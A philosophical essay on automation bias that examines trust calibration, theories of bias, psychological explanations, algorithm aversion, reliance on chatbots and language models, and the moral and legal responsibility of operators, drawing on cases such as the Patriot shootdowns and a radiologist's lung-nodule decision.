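Externalists think that justification also depends on facts the person may be unaware of, such as whether the process behind a belief is reliable. Their answer depends on which process they assess. Durán's computational reliabilism assesses the algorithm, and an algorithm that is wrong 25% of the time when everyone thinks it is wrong 5% of the time is unlikely to count as reliable. On that reading, the officer's beliefs about applicants are unjustified, though the officer has an excuse for holding them. But an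 externalist could instead assess the process of believing a reputable auditor, which usually leads to the truth. *Believing on Trust* (2014) proposes such a reliabilist account, on which people can gain justified beliefs by trusting a source. The officer's belief that the software is 95% accurate could then be justified even though it is false.

J. Adam Carter's theory allows both assessments. His *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* treats trusting as a performance with an aim, as Ernest Sosa had treated belief. Sosa often compares belief to archery, where a skilful shot can miss because of a gust of wind and a clumsy one can hit. The officer with the spoiled audit trusted skilfully but missed. Someone who trusts a sound program because they like its logo has hit the target by luck, so they deserve no credit for their calibration.

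Calibration therefore describes from the outside how trust compares with reliability. Telling users to "trust the system exactly as much as it deserves" gives them advice no easier to follow than "believe what is true". Users can, however, adjust their trust to the evidence. Suppose the officer later reviews 20 predictions and finds that five were wrong. That result is about 90 times as likely if the software is right 75% of the time as if it is right 95% of the time. An officer who sees it and still trusts the software at 95% is no longer just unlucky. An internalist would say that the officer's reasons no longer support this trust, and most externalists would agree that the errors defeat whatever justification the audit gave.

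This also distinguishes over-trust from automation bias, which requires accessible evidence that the system is wrong. Until the errors become known, the officer over-trusts the software without showing automation bias. Employers and designers are often better placed than users to find out how reliable a system is, so calibration is a more suitable standard for them.

### Whether over-trust explains the errors

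Jovchevski and colleagues contrast two explanations of automation bias. The first, which they draw from the work of Mosier and Skitka, is that people follow the machine to save the effort of looking for information, whatever they think of its authority. The second is that people follow it because they trust it too much. Parasuraman and Manzey took the second view in their 2010 review, which said that over-trust induces both complacency and automation bias.

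Explaining an error by over-trust risks being circular. Jovchevski and colleagues report that researchers generally understand over-trust as partly psychological and partly behavioural. If following a false alarm is part of what "over-trust" means, then over-trust can't explain why a pilot followed one. Lee and See avoid this problem by separating the attitude of trust from the behaviour. Researchers can then measure trust with a questionnaire and test whether people who trust a system more also monitor it less.

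The evidence linking greater trust to worse monitoring is weak. Bagheri and Jamieson found no such link in 2004. The eye-tracking version of the gauge experiment suggested that people can monitor a system less without reporting more trust in it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two experiments in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching automated systems. More trust was associated with worse monitoring, but only when the two experiments were pooled.

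A real link between trust and monitoring may have gone undetected because the samples were small. With 24 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.4 or larger to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a modest one would often be missed. Pooling data from several experiments makes a modest correlation easier to detect, but it can also produce a false one. This can happen if some unrelated factor, such as a harder display, led people in one experiment to both trust the system more and monitor it less than people in the others.

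Even a solid correlation between trust and poor monitoring would not show that trust is the cause, since people who rarely look at a system see fewer of its failures and could equally come to trust it for that reason. Researchers would have to measure trust before people start work, or change it deliberately, to tell which comes first.

A general tendency to trust machines doesn't predict errors well either. Lee and See report that scores on a questionnaire designed to measure this tendency are not clearly related to misuse. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, high scorers detected 53.4% of the failures of a system with constant reliability, while low scorers detected only 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect if trusting people were more careless. Lee and See compare this result with research on trust between people, which has found that highly trusting people are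 no more gullible than others and may be better at predicting who deserves trust. They suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that such people may also be better at adjusting their trust in a machine.

Skitka and her colleagues measured something closer to over-trust, the belief that computers make better decisions than people. Jovchevski and colleagues report that this belief was only weakly related to commission errors in one study. In earlier work, it had strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer's recommendation against contrary information. Skitka and her colleagues attributed the difference to the fact that all the information in the earlier work was easy to see. When information is harder to get, vigilance and effort matter more.

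If they are right, over-trust explains strong automation bias better than it explains weak automation bias. Someone who has both the computer's answer and the gauge reading in mind has to choose between them, and a high opinion of computers can influence that choice. Someone who never looks at the gauge doesn't face that choice, and while they might have skipped the gauge because they trusted the computer, they might equally have been busy, tired or out of the habit.

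Researchers studying newer AI systems often assume that trust matters. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* calls it a key determinant of whether people rely on automation too much or too little. In a 2025 survey, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that workers with more confidence in an AI reported less critical thinking, which fits this assumption. But workers might report both simply because they remember a task as easy, and neither report shows whether the AI deserved their confidence.

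If Nguyen is right about what trust is, the questionnaires may also have been measuring the wrong thing. Asking people how reliable a system is, or how much they trust it, reveals their opinion of it but may not reveal whether they question its answers while using it. As with the memory researcher, people's opinion of a system may not match how they treat its answers. That could explain why ratings of trust predict monitoring so poorly.

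However, if the only sign of an unquestioning attitude is that somebody didn't check, the attitude is just another name for not checking. It can explain the failure to check only if it also predicts something else, such as how obvious a fault must be before a person starts to look, or whether people who ignore small signs on one task also ignore them on another. Skitka's "Verify" prompts failed to reduce errors, which may point to such an attitude, since people disposed to dismiss questions about the aid would ignore the prompts, but people who were too busy with the joystick to take in an extra word would ignore them too.

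## Whether automation bias is a kind of its own

People can be too ready to follow other people as well as machines. A captain may accept what an experienced co-pilot says without looking at the instruments, and a junior doctor may drop a correct diagnosis because a consultant disagrees. If a pilot who follows a faulty checklist makes the same mistake as one who follows a faulty automated system, "automation bias" may be only a name for over-trust when it involves a machine, much as "seasickness" is a name for motion sickness on a boat.

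Automation bias would be distinct in a stronger sense if it met one or more of these tests:

- it breaks a norm that other biases do not break;
- it has a psychological mechanism of its own;
- it depends on the source being a machine;
- it needs remedies of its own.

Automation bias might pass some tests for being a kind of its own and fail others. Seasickness and carsickness, for example, have the same mechanism but different remedies, since only a carsick passenger can ask to get out and walk.

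### Two theories of what a bias is

Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, reviews attempts to find a single category behind what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers call bias. Her own *functional* theory, which she applies to social biases in *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (2024), identifies biases by what they do, which is to help us cope with *underdetermination*, where the evidence fits more than one explanation. A shaded disc in a photograph, for example, could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, and people see a bump because their visual system assumes that light comes from above. In a definition that Jovchevski and colleagues quote, Johnson calls biases "non-evidential assumptions" that systematically reduce the possible explanations to a manageable number. Biases in this sense are not bad in themselves, and Antony (2022), in *The Importance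 of Being Partial*, likewise argues that without them people could not get from limited sensory experience to knowledge of the world.

On this theory, following a machine can involve a bias even when the machine is right. A fire warning could come from a real fire, a broken sensor or a wire connected to the wrong engine, and a pilot who takes the warning at face value has dismissed the last two possibilities without testing them. The students in Skitka's flight simulator would have shown the same bias in following the directives that helped them as in following the six that misled them. Psychologists count only the errors as automation bias, so their term would cover the times when a generally useful assumption fails.

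The word "non-evidential" causes some difficulty, because a user who has seen a system succeed hundreds of times has evidence for trusting it. But that record can't establish that the next case resembles the earlier ones. The user has to assume it does, and that assumption fails when a lender uses software tested on salaried applicants to assess a freelance musician. People make the same assumption about thermometers and colleagues, so Johnson's theory gives no reason to treat machines as a special case unless people also assume something about machines in particular, such as that computers don't make mistakes.

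In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly defends a *norm-theoretic* account, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Kelly recognises two senses of the word. Calling a referee biased criticises the referee for departing from a norm of impartiality. A biased coin departs just as systematically from the standard that fair coins set, but calling it biased is not a criticism.

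A loan officer who sides with much more accurate software is following a good norm, so the occasional errors are not bias in the critical sense. One bad decision also would not be enough to show a systematic departure from a norm.

Kelly's account also lets us judge a person's way of deciding separately from the result. A review in Public Discourse gives the example of a pollster who interviews people from only one small city, which happens to be perfectly representative of the country. The pollster's method is biased even though the result is not. A pilot who obeys every directive without looking at the gauges is in the same position whenever the directive is right.

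Conversely, an officer with excellent reasons for trusting the software may refuse too many freelancers without breaking any norm of reasoning. Their decisions would then be biased only in the sense that a coin can be biased. Without this second sense, calling the decisions biased would imply a criticism that the officer doesn't deserve. Berker (2025) argues against positing the second sense in *Comments on Kelly*, and Kelly defends his theory against Berker and other critics in *In Defense of Bias* (2025).

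If Kelly is right, applying the test of a separate norm requires identifying which norm people break when they wrongly follow a machine. The most likely candidates are to check a source when checking is worth the time and effort, and to weigh each piece of evidence by its reliability. Neither norm is specific to machines. If a co-pilot and the electronic checklist were wrong in exactly the same cases, the captain should check both equally often.

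### Six older explanations

If a better-known tendency explained automation bias, it would have no mechanism of its own. The simplest candidate is *mental economy*, the tendency to avoid mental effort where possible. Some psychologists call people "cognitive misers" for this reason, and following a machine is easier than gathering evidence. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina as evidence that people think less hard when they receive AI advice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. Mental economy explains why people skip checks, but not why somebody who has already done the work would abandon their own conclusion. A loan officer who has read the whole application and reached a decision saves little effort by switching to the software's answer.

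*Inattention* fits omission errors well. In much of the early research, people had several tasks, which suggested that they missed errors because they were busy elsewhere. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found automation bias in people with only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram or looking for cancer on a scan. Inattention also needs an explanation. Skitka's unaided students were as busy as the aided ones and missed almost nothing, so the aid must have changed what the aided students attended to.

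*Deference to authority* could explain why the officer gives up a considered judgement. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, many participants gave another person what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grüzner, 2023) suggests that too much trust in a machine might similarly lead people to act against their better knowledge. But obedience explains little about omission errors, because when an alarm fails to sound there is no order to obey. It also fits Skitka's students badly, since they trusted the gauges more than the aid and so had no reason to regard the aid as the higher authority.

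*Anchoring*, the pull of a figure already seen, is harder to separate from automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues reported both among pathologists, but when they looked at the effect of experience, they used each expert's reliance on the AI as a proxy for both. That part of the analysis cannot show whether the experts had two biases or one. Anchoring suits percentages better than yes-or-no directives, and a missing alert supplies no figure. It also doesn't explain why a figure should have more influence when it comes from a computer. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that a computer's figure may have more influence, since people seem to take algorithmic advice more readily than participants in older experiments took human advice, but comparing separate experiments is a weak test.

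*Confirmation bias* is the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. It may explain why pilots in a simulator, once convinced by a false alert, remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there. But it can't explain why they believed the alert. If people form their own view before they see the machine's, confirmation bias should protect them, because it makes them slow to change their minds. The pathologists were generally unwilling to adopt recommendations that contradicted them, which may be an example.

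*Social loafing* is doing less on a shared task than one would alone, because somebody else will make up the difference. An operator might rely on a machine in the same way. Skitka's experiment with co-pilots is consistent with this. If one person misses 40% of unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss only 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4), yet her pairs did about as badly as individuals. They may have left the watching to each other, or the aid may have drawn their attention away from the same gauges at the same moments. People usually loaf less when they have to answer for their own contribution, and in an experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy. But loafing concerns how hard people work, so it doesn't explain why someone who works hard and finds evidence against the machine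 would follow it anyway.

Psychologists defined automation bias mainly by its outcome, so we would expect that none of these tendencies covers every case. An error counts as a commission error whatever mental process led to it. "Road accident" is a similar category, since it includes crashes caused by drivers who were drunk, asleep or reading a text message.

### Effort, trust and attention

Jovchevski and colleagues contrast two explanations of automation bias: people follow the machine to save effort, or they trust it too much. They see a rough parallel between these explanations and Johnson's and Kelly's philosophical theories of bias. On their *cognitive-heuristic account*, following the machine helps people cope with limited time and evidence, as biases do on Johnson's theory. Their *over-trust account* has a norm built into it, as Kelly's theory does.

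People may come to over-trust a system through good experiences with it or through its reputation, and an employer that discourages staff from challenging the system can add to this. The two accounts lead to different expectations:

| | If people are saving effort | If people over-trust the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Their opinion of the machine | May be low | Higher than it deserves |
| Contrary evidence | Mostly unseen | Sometimes seen and overruled |
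| Effect of putting all the evidence in plain view | Removes most errors | Leaves many errors |
| Effect of revealing the machine's true accuracy | Small, if checking is still hard | Large |

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying, with advice from AI systems of differing quality. When participants didn't know that their adviser was poor, they detected fewer truths and lies than they could have alone. Their performance recovered once they learned how good the adviser was. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its quality. Participants' expectations about AI contributed to their over-reliance, which favours the over-trust account.

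In an exercise on paper, students choosing between a flight computer and engine gauges mostly followed the more reliable source. This result fits both the heuristic account and its rival, because the experimenters had told the students how reliable each source was, which removed any over-trust. Both accounts are probably right about different people, or about the same people at different times.

Parasuraman and Manzey tried to bring these explanations together in a 2010 review, arguing that complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of automation, with attention at the centre of both. Characteristics of the person, the situation and the system combine to make an operator rely too much on the system and attend too little to the raw evidence. The result is complacency in someone who monitors a machine and automation bias in someone who makes decisions with a machine's advice. The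 review also lists conditions that increase the bias, including an aid that recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis, and a lack of information about the aid's confidence level in each case. Both conditions plausibly give users less reason to look further.

This explains why researchers have such trouble telling complacency from automation bias when an operator misses something. But Parasuraman and Manzey also held that over-trust starts the process, and the evidence linking measured trust to monitoring is weak. Attention is also a more useful idea when an operator never looks at a gauge, which a camera can record, than when the operator reads the gauge correctly and sides with the machine. In the second case, saying that the operator "paid too little attention" to the gauge may only repeat that they gave it too little weight. The integration therefore works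 better for weak automation bias than for strong. Where it works, it makes automation bias look less distinct, because the bias is no longer fully separate even from complacency.

### The same advice from a person

Experimenters can test whether people judge advice differently when it comes from a machine by keeping the advice the same and changing who supposedly gave it. *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998) reports such a test with 84 people. Expert systems were an early form of AI that typically drew conclusions from if-then rules. The participants thought them more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice on it supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as a set of rules. These were opinions, however, and a person can find an adviser objective and still disagree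 with the advice.

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, drew on the elaboration likelihood model, a general theory of persuasion. According to this theory, people sometimes examine the arguments and sometimes rely on surface cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. A computer as the source of advice could be such a cue, like a doctor's white coat. The machine would then affect whether people accept the advice, but through the same process by which salespeople and politicians persuade them.

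In *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024), Klingbeil and colleagues studied how people acted on advice in a trust game, where players met a new partner in each of six rounds. Jovchevski and colleagues report that one player in each pair saw the other's past choices, judged whether the other would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate too. In the fourth round, some players received advice labelled as coming from an AI or an expert. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received AI advice to cooperate. Expert advice had no significant effect.

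The jump from 6% to 44% is large, and it is hard to put down to rational deference. In the version of the game that Schreck and colleagues described in 2023, a player who cooperates hands over their whole stake, which triples, and the partner either returns half of the total or keeps everything. The player ends up with one and a half times the stake or with nothing, so cooperating pays only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to return the money. Suppose a player puts the chance at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Raising the odds to 2 to 1 takes evidence 18 times as strong in one direction as in the other, which means advice that is right about 95% of the time. The players had received no earlier advice in the game, so nothing there had shown them that the AI was so accurate. (Some may have cooperated out of generosity, but so could players in the control group.)

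The evidence for a difference between AI and expert advice is weaker. Finding a significant effect for one kind of advice but not the other does not show that the two effects differ. For example, with 30 people in each group, a cooperation rate of 20% under expert advice would not differ significantly from either 6% or 44%. To conclude that the AI label made the difference, researchers need to compare the AI and expert groups directly. Players might also reasonably have thought that an AI was better than a human expert at finding patterns in a stranger's past choices.

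Dzindolet and colleagues showed in 2002 that people can favour machines before seeing them work. They asked participants to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do at a detection task, and most expected the automated aid to do much better. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the group also found that explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased people's trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. The explanation may have made the errors seem like exceptions.

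Other influences on reliance seem to be the same whether the adviser is a person or a machine. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence in oneself and confidence in the source affect reliance on both AI and human advisers. People ask other people for advice less often when they are sure of themselves and more often when they think the advice is good. In a student dissertation, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to improve Decision Making*, Fortuin (2022) found that people relied more on an AI than on a person when they evaluated an employee or predicted a stock's closing price, and that trust in the source accounted for the whole difference. If that holds up, people relied more on the AI because they gave it more of the trust they also give each other.

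### When people reject the machine

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named a tendency that looks like the opposite of automation bias *algorithm aversion*. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it did better than a human. *Choice Overload as an antidote to algorithm aversion* (2024) describes many people as sceptical of any algorithm with a success rate below 100%. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the contrary result, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. Schreck and colleagues list the 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues as evidence of aversion, while Jovchevski and colleagues use it as evidence of over-trust.

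These findings are easier to reconcile if people start out expecting too much of machines. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a system is right 99% of the time and a 10% chance that it is right only 60% of the time. They expect it to be right about 95% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is the better system drops from 90% to about 18%, because the better system rarely makes mistakes, and its expected accuracy falls to about 67%. If the same person is certain that a human adviser is right 80% of the time, one mistake by the adviser won't change that estimate. They would therefore prefer the machine at first, but the adviser once each had made a mistake.

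Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice*, found that people who played rock–paper–scissors with an algorithm's help often relied too little on its recommendations, particularly after early errors, and relied on them more after early successes. An operator who never notices a machine's errors therefore has no reason to become averse to it.

High expectations cannot be the whole explanation, since they vary with how an experimenter presents the machine. In 2021 Hou and Jung found that changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm could reverse which one people followed. Pairing an "expert" with a "simple program", for example, sets up a different comparison from pairing a "student" with an "advanced AI". This is a problem for the view that automation bias depends on machines as such, because people seem to respond to how competent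 they think the particular machine is.

### When the machine resembles an adviser

Most older experiments used alarms, checklists and directives. A chatbot can converse, give reasons and apologise, so users may treat it less like an instrument and more like a colleague. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this makes it easier for users to let the chatbot judge for them. They are particularly concerned with *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that some language models generate before their final answer. Many products show users a version of this text labelled with words like "thinking" or "reasoning", although it may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

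Seeing human qualities in a machine makes it something people could defer to, but they actually defer when they also think it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues don't claim that seeming human is enough by itself, just as we wouldn't ask someone to calculate a drug dose merely because they have a mind.

Lack and colleagues contrast a chatbot with a washing machine that always underestimates how long it will take. Its owner soon learns to add ten minutes, because they can see when it actually finishes. But a reader has to open the original article to find the errors in a chatbot's summary of it, and Lack and colleagues cite a figure that less than 1% of people click the link to check one of Google's AI-written search summaries. That figure is hard to interpret, since many searches are trivial and some readers may check elsewhere. Their argument is also mainly conceptual, and they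 acknowledge that a displayed chain of thought need not increase deference.

If they are right, though, a conversational system can persuade users in two ways. Users may think it objective because it is a computer, as Dijkstra's participants did, and find it convincing because it explains itself as a person would. When someone accepts a false answer from such a system, it is hard to tell how much of the error is automation bias and how much is the ordinary tendency to believe a fluent speaker.

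Omission errors also look different with chatbots. A chatbot has no alarm that should have sounded, but a patient who asks about a drug and reads nothing about alcohol may conclude that drinking is safe, much as a pilot may take a quiet warning panel to mean that nothing is wrong. The patient is less likely to see evidence against that conclusion, because the pilot has an altimeter on the same panel, while the patient would have to think of the question and look up the answer.

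### Language models that trust their tools

Language models now use tools themselves, and in *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when those tools are wrong. They had models inspect code for security flaws, with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others falsely reported that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The study covered 916 flawed functions, each paired with its repaired version, and eleven set-ups of models from four companies.

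False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often increased it, apparently because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. A further experiment with seven new models confirmed that false assurances shifted verdicts more than false alarms did.

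These errors resemble automation bias, since the model's input included the code that contradicted the note. In a preliminary study, one model's statements about the details of the code were nearly always correct, yet in several cases it dropped a correct verdict in favour of a note, which is close to the strong form of automation bias. A language model doesn't get bored and has no joystick task competing for its attention, so this kind of error can occur without either.

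It would be too quick to conclude that human psychology has nothing to do with it. The models learned from text that people wrote, and may have picked up the habit of accepting a tool's report from there. The same outward error can also have different causes in people and in software. The two patterns don't match closely in any case. Skitka's students were more often misled by false directives than by silence, while the models resisted false alarms better than false assurances. (A false assurance says more than silence does, so the comparison is rough.)

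The experiment does help to classify automation bias. On Johnson's theory, anything that functions as a bias is one, whether it is in a brain or a program. Kelly also allows many sorts of things to be biased. By either standard, a language model can have automation bias, and human psychology is needed only to explain why people have it.

### How distinct it is

On the evidence so far, no norm of reasoning applies only to automation bias. The right amount of checking and deference is the same for a machine as for a colleague who is equally accurate, makes the same errors and takes as long to check. A moral norm might, however, apply only to deference to machines. Jovchevski and colleagues think people have a duty to exercise human judgement in high-stakes decisions, and someone who defers to a colleague at least leaves the decision with a human being.

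Automation bias also does not seem to have its own mechanism. People save effort, fail to notice things and overrate sources even when no machine is involved, and different cases of automation bias involve different mixtures of these tendencies. Even the belief that computers are especially objective, which is the best candidate for a distinctive ingredient, appears to work as beliefs about a source usually do.

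Automation bias depends only partly on the advice coming from a machine. People can make the same kind of mistake without one, but labelling advice as an AI's can change what they think of it and may change what they do. That effect can disappear or reverse when they see an error or read a different description.

The case for separate remedies is better, though many remedies apply to both people and machines. Forming a view before hearing advice is sensible whether the advice comes from a person or a program. But a designer can change a machine aid, unlike a human co-pilot, to display the evidence instead of issuing a directive. A bank can also run its loan software on thousands of old applications to find out where it fails, which would be impractical with an employee. The bank has more reason to test the software, too, because one fault can mislead every officer who uses it, in the same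 kind of case and on the same day.

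## Whose failure it is and what is wrong with it

When a loan officer follows faulty software and refuses a good applicant, the fault may lie with the officer, the employer who set the workload, the developers who tested the software only on salaried people, or several of them at once. The case against the officer depends partly on whether they failed to look at the contrary evidence or looked and deferred to the software anyway.

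### Negligence

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the evidence against the machine, can amount to negligence. Negligent people mean no harm, but they take less care than the situation demands and so expose others to avoidable risk. Weak automation bias is negligent only if the evidence was accessible and the person had both a duty to look for it and time to do so. A visitor who walks past a hospital monitor showing an abnormal reading has no duty to act on it, but the nurse in charge does.

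In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand held that skipping a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The rule for deciding whether a check is worth making has the same form, but under Hand's test other people's losses count in full. An officer who considers only the bank's losses can therefore be negligent towards the applicant.

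Criminal liability usually requires more than carelessness. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, considers an armed drone that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy military vehicle. The operator either authorises the attack or fails to stop it. Whether this is a war crime depends on the operator's state of mind, and the state of mind required varies between laws.

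| What the law requires | Operator who never doubted the machine | Operator who saw a risk of error and went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge: knew the target was civilian and meant to attack it | Not guilty | Usually not guilty |
| Recklessness: accepted the possibility that it was civilian | Not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Negligence: took an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have avoided | Possibly guilty | Possibly guilty |

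The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so automation bias will usually protect an operator from conviction there. An honest mistaken belief doesn't have to be reasonable. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. Negligence is the only standard in the table that covers someone who never thought about the risk. Under English law, a person is negligent if they fall below the standard of a reasonable person, while the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal laws, requires a "gross deviation" from that standard. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a negligence offence for automated weapons, perhaps with lower sentences than for intentional crimes.

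Under a recklessness standard, strong automation bias is more likely than weak to make an operator guilty, because someone who has looked at the contrary evidence is more likely to have seen the risk. This gives operators a perverse incentive not to look. The legal scholar Tim McFarland proposes treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge, which would partly remove that incentive because operators could not escape guilt by deliberately avoiding information that cast doubt on the machine. No case at the International Criminal Court had adopted this reading when Coco was writing.

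### The Patriot crews

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system identified a British Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. In the same war, a Patriot system also shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

Researchers often cite these incidents as examples of automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues do, but it is doubtful that the incidents meet the conditions for it. Investigators found that operators had noticed some of the displays were wrong. This gave the operators an undercutting defeater, a reason to distrust the displays but not a reason to think the object was friendly. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to investigate within a minute to learn more, and if the object had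 been a missile, the delay could have killed them.

Coco lists poor training among the reasons that crew trusted the system. Jovchevski and colleagues define accessible evidence by the expertise a role requires, which may be more than the person in the role has. A crew whose army never taught them to recognise the system's mistakes could therefore show automation bias under their definition, although the fault would lie mainly with whoever trained them.

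Time matters in the same way. Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used during the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets, some of which analysts approved within seconds. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, the resulting killings were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. The same reasoning should clear a Patriot crew of bias if a minute was too short to verify a target. The two cases may still differ morally, because nobody on the crew's own side chose how quickly a missile might arrive, whereas somebody in an organisation decides how long its analysts spend on each target.

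A Patriot system can be set to wait for the operator's permission to fire or to fire unless the operator stops it. In the second setting, a mistaken attack involves the operator's failure to act. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes Marta Bo's analysis of such failures, which depends on whether the operator had a legal duty to act and was able to. The analysis also assumes that the operator had enough control over the weapon, and a nominal power to press a button may not provide that control.

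Operators who doubt their machines can still be to blame. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and one reported cause was that the crew trusted their computer's assessment too little.

### The radiologist and the nodule

Someone with strong automation bias has looked at the evidence, so it is less fitting to call them negligent. Jovchevski and colleagues think that deferring to the machine can still wrong people, either by compromising the operator's own autonomy or by failing the person the decision affects.

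Their main example is an experienced radiologist whose system classifies a lung nodule as benign, which means sending the patient home without follow-up. She sees that the nodule has spiky edges and the patient has a significant smoking history, and she knows both are established warning signs. She judges that the nodule is probably not benign but follows the system anyway, because she believes it is more authoritative than she is.

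One argument draws on *procedural* theories of autonomy, according to which an action is a person's own if it comes from beliefs and desires that they formed in the right way and that fit together. The philosopher John Christman says that autonomous people don't act on beliefs they could easily recognise as incompatible. The radiologist's judgement implies that she should order follow-up, but she doesn't.

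But she may have changed her mind. Suppose her own reading puts the chance of cancer at 70%, and the system is 20 times as likely to answer "benign" when a nodule of this sort is benign as when it is malignant. If she counts the system's answer of "benign" as evidence, her estimate falls to about 10%. She now believes that the nodule is probably benign, and this doesn't contradict the 70%, which was her estimate before she considered the system's answer.

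If she still thinks the nodule is probably malignant, her beliefs do conflict, since she also thinks the system knows better. But she could make them consistent by either accepting or rejecting the system's answer, so consistency alone doesn't determine which belief she should give up.

She makes a different mistake when she sends the patient home without follow-up, because a 10% chance of cancer is far too high for that. If she required the chance to be below 1%, a "benign" result would justify her decision only if the system were more than 230 times as likely to give that result for a benign nodule of this sort as for a malignant one. Her beliefs can therefore be consistent and accurate while her decision is still wrong, because she has treated "probably benign" as "safe to ignore".

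Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the argument from inconsistency applies only to people who are confident in their own judgement. For others, they offer an argument based on Gerald Dworkin's view that autonomous people can examine their motives and change them. They extend this view to beliefs, so a person whose trust in a system never responds to signs of error may not hold that trust autonomously. They concede that one apparent error need not change anyone's overall opinion of a system, but they are concerned about people who keep deferring as errors accumulate.

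How much an operator's trust in a system should fall when they disagree depends on how reliable her own judgement is. Suppose the radiologist's yes-or-no judgements are right 80% of the time, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that the system is right 95% of the time and a 10% chance that it is right only 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, one disagreement should lower her confidence in the 95% figure from 90% to about 86%. If they disagree on ten of 20 patients, it should fall to about 42%, even if she never learns who was right. If she still felt 90% sure after that, she would be ignoring evidence.

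It is less clear that she would have lost her autonomy. A gambler who keeps betting on a "lucky" number after a hundred losses reasons badly, but we would normally say the bets are still his own choice. The argument is incomplete without a further reason to think the radiologist *cannot* revise her trust, and the fact that she hasn't revised it is only weak evidence that she can't.

### Whether deferring shows a lack of self-respect

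*Substantive* theories of autonomy require people to have certain attitudes towards themselves. On this basis, Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an operator who defers despite contrary evidence may no longer regard herself as a legitimate authority on the decision. They put much of the responsibility on the workplace. People often see a computer's output as neutral and objective, and some employers make staff write a long justification for departing from it but not for agreeing with it. As staff practise less, they lose skill and then confidence, and they take the system's successes as a reason to rely on it still more.

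This is a real danger, but deference alone doesn't show that it has occurred. A family doctor who accepts a cardiologist's reading of a heart trace thinks the cardiologist is the better judge of heart traces, but can still see deciding what to do next, with the patient, as their own job. Likewise, a radiologist could believe that the system is better at classifying nodules without doubting that she is entitled to order another scan. The argument applies to someone who no longer thinks she is entitled to disagree. If her employer taught her to feel that way, she is more a victim of the arrangement than the one to blame for it.

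### What the radiologist owes the patient

The moral argument concerns the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues start from the objection that letting an autonomous weapon decide to kill fails to respect human dignity, because a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life. Many people conclude that a human must take part in such decisions. That person must be able to justify the decision to those it affects, using reasons that bear on the particular case, rather than just approve the machine's output.

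If the patient later turned out to have cancer, the radiologist might explain that there were signs of it but that the system had generally been reliable. She would be giving a reason about the system in place of reasons about the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues think this explanation is not enough when so much is at stake.

Greater accuracy can weaken this objection, depending on which cases the accuracy figure covers. Suppose researchers had tested the system on thousands of spiky nodules in heavy smokers, and only one in 1,000 of those it called benign had proved malignant. The radiologist could tell the patient this and explain that further tests carry risks too. The figure is a reason about the patient, since it gives the chance that someone with this kind of nodule has cancer. Doctors justify treatment in much the same way when they rely on a blood test whose chemistry they could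 not reproduce. If the radiologist overruled such a system because she felt obliged to use her own judgement, the patient might reasonably object to bearing the extra risk.

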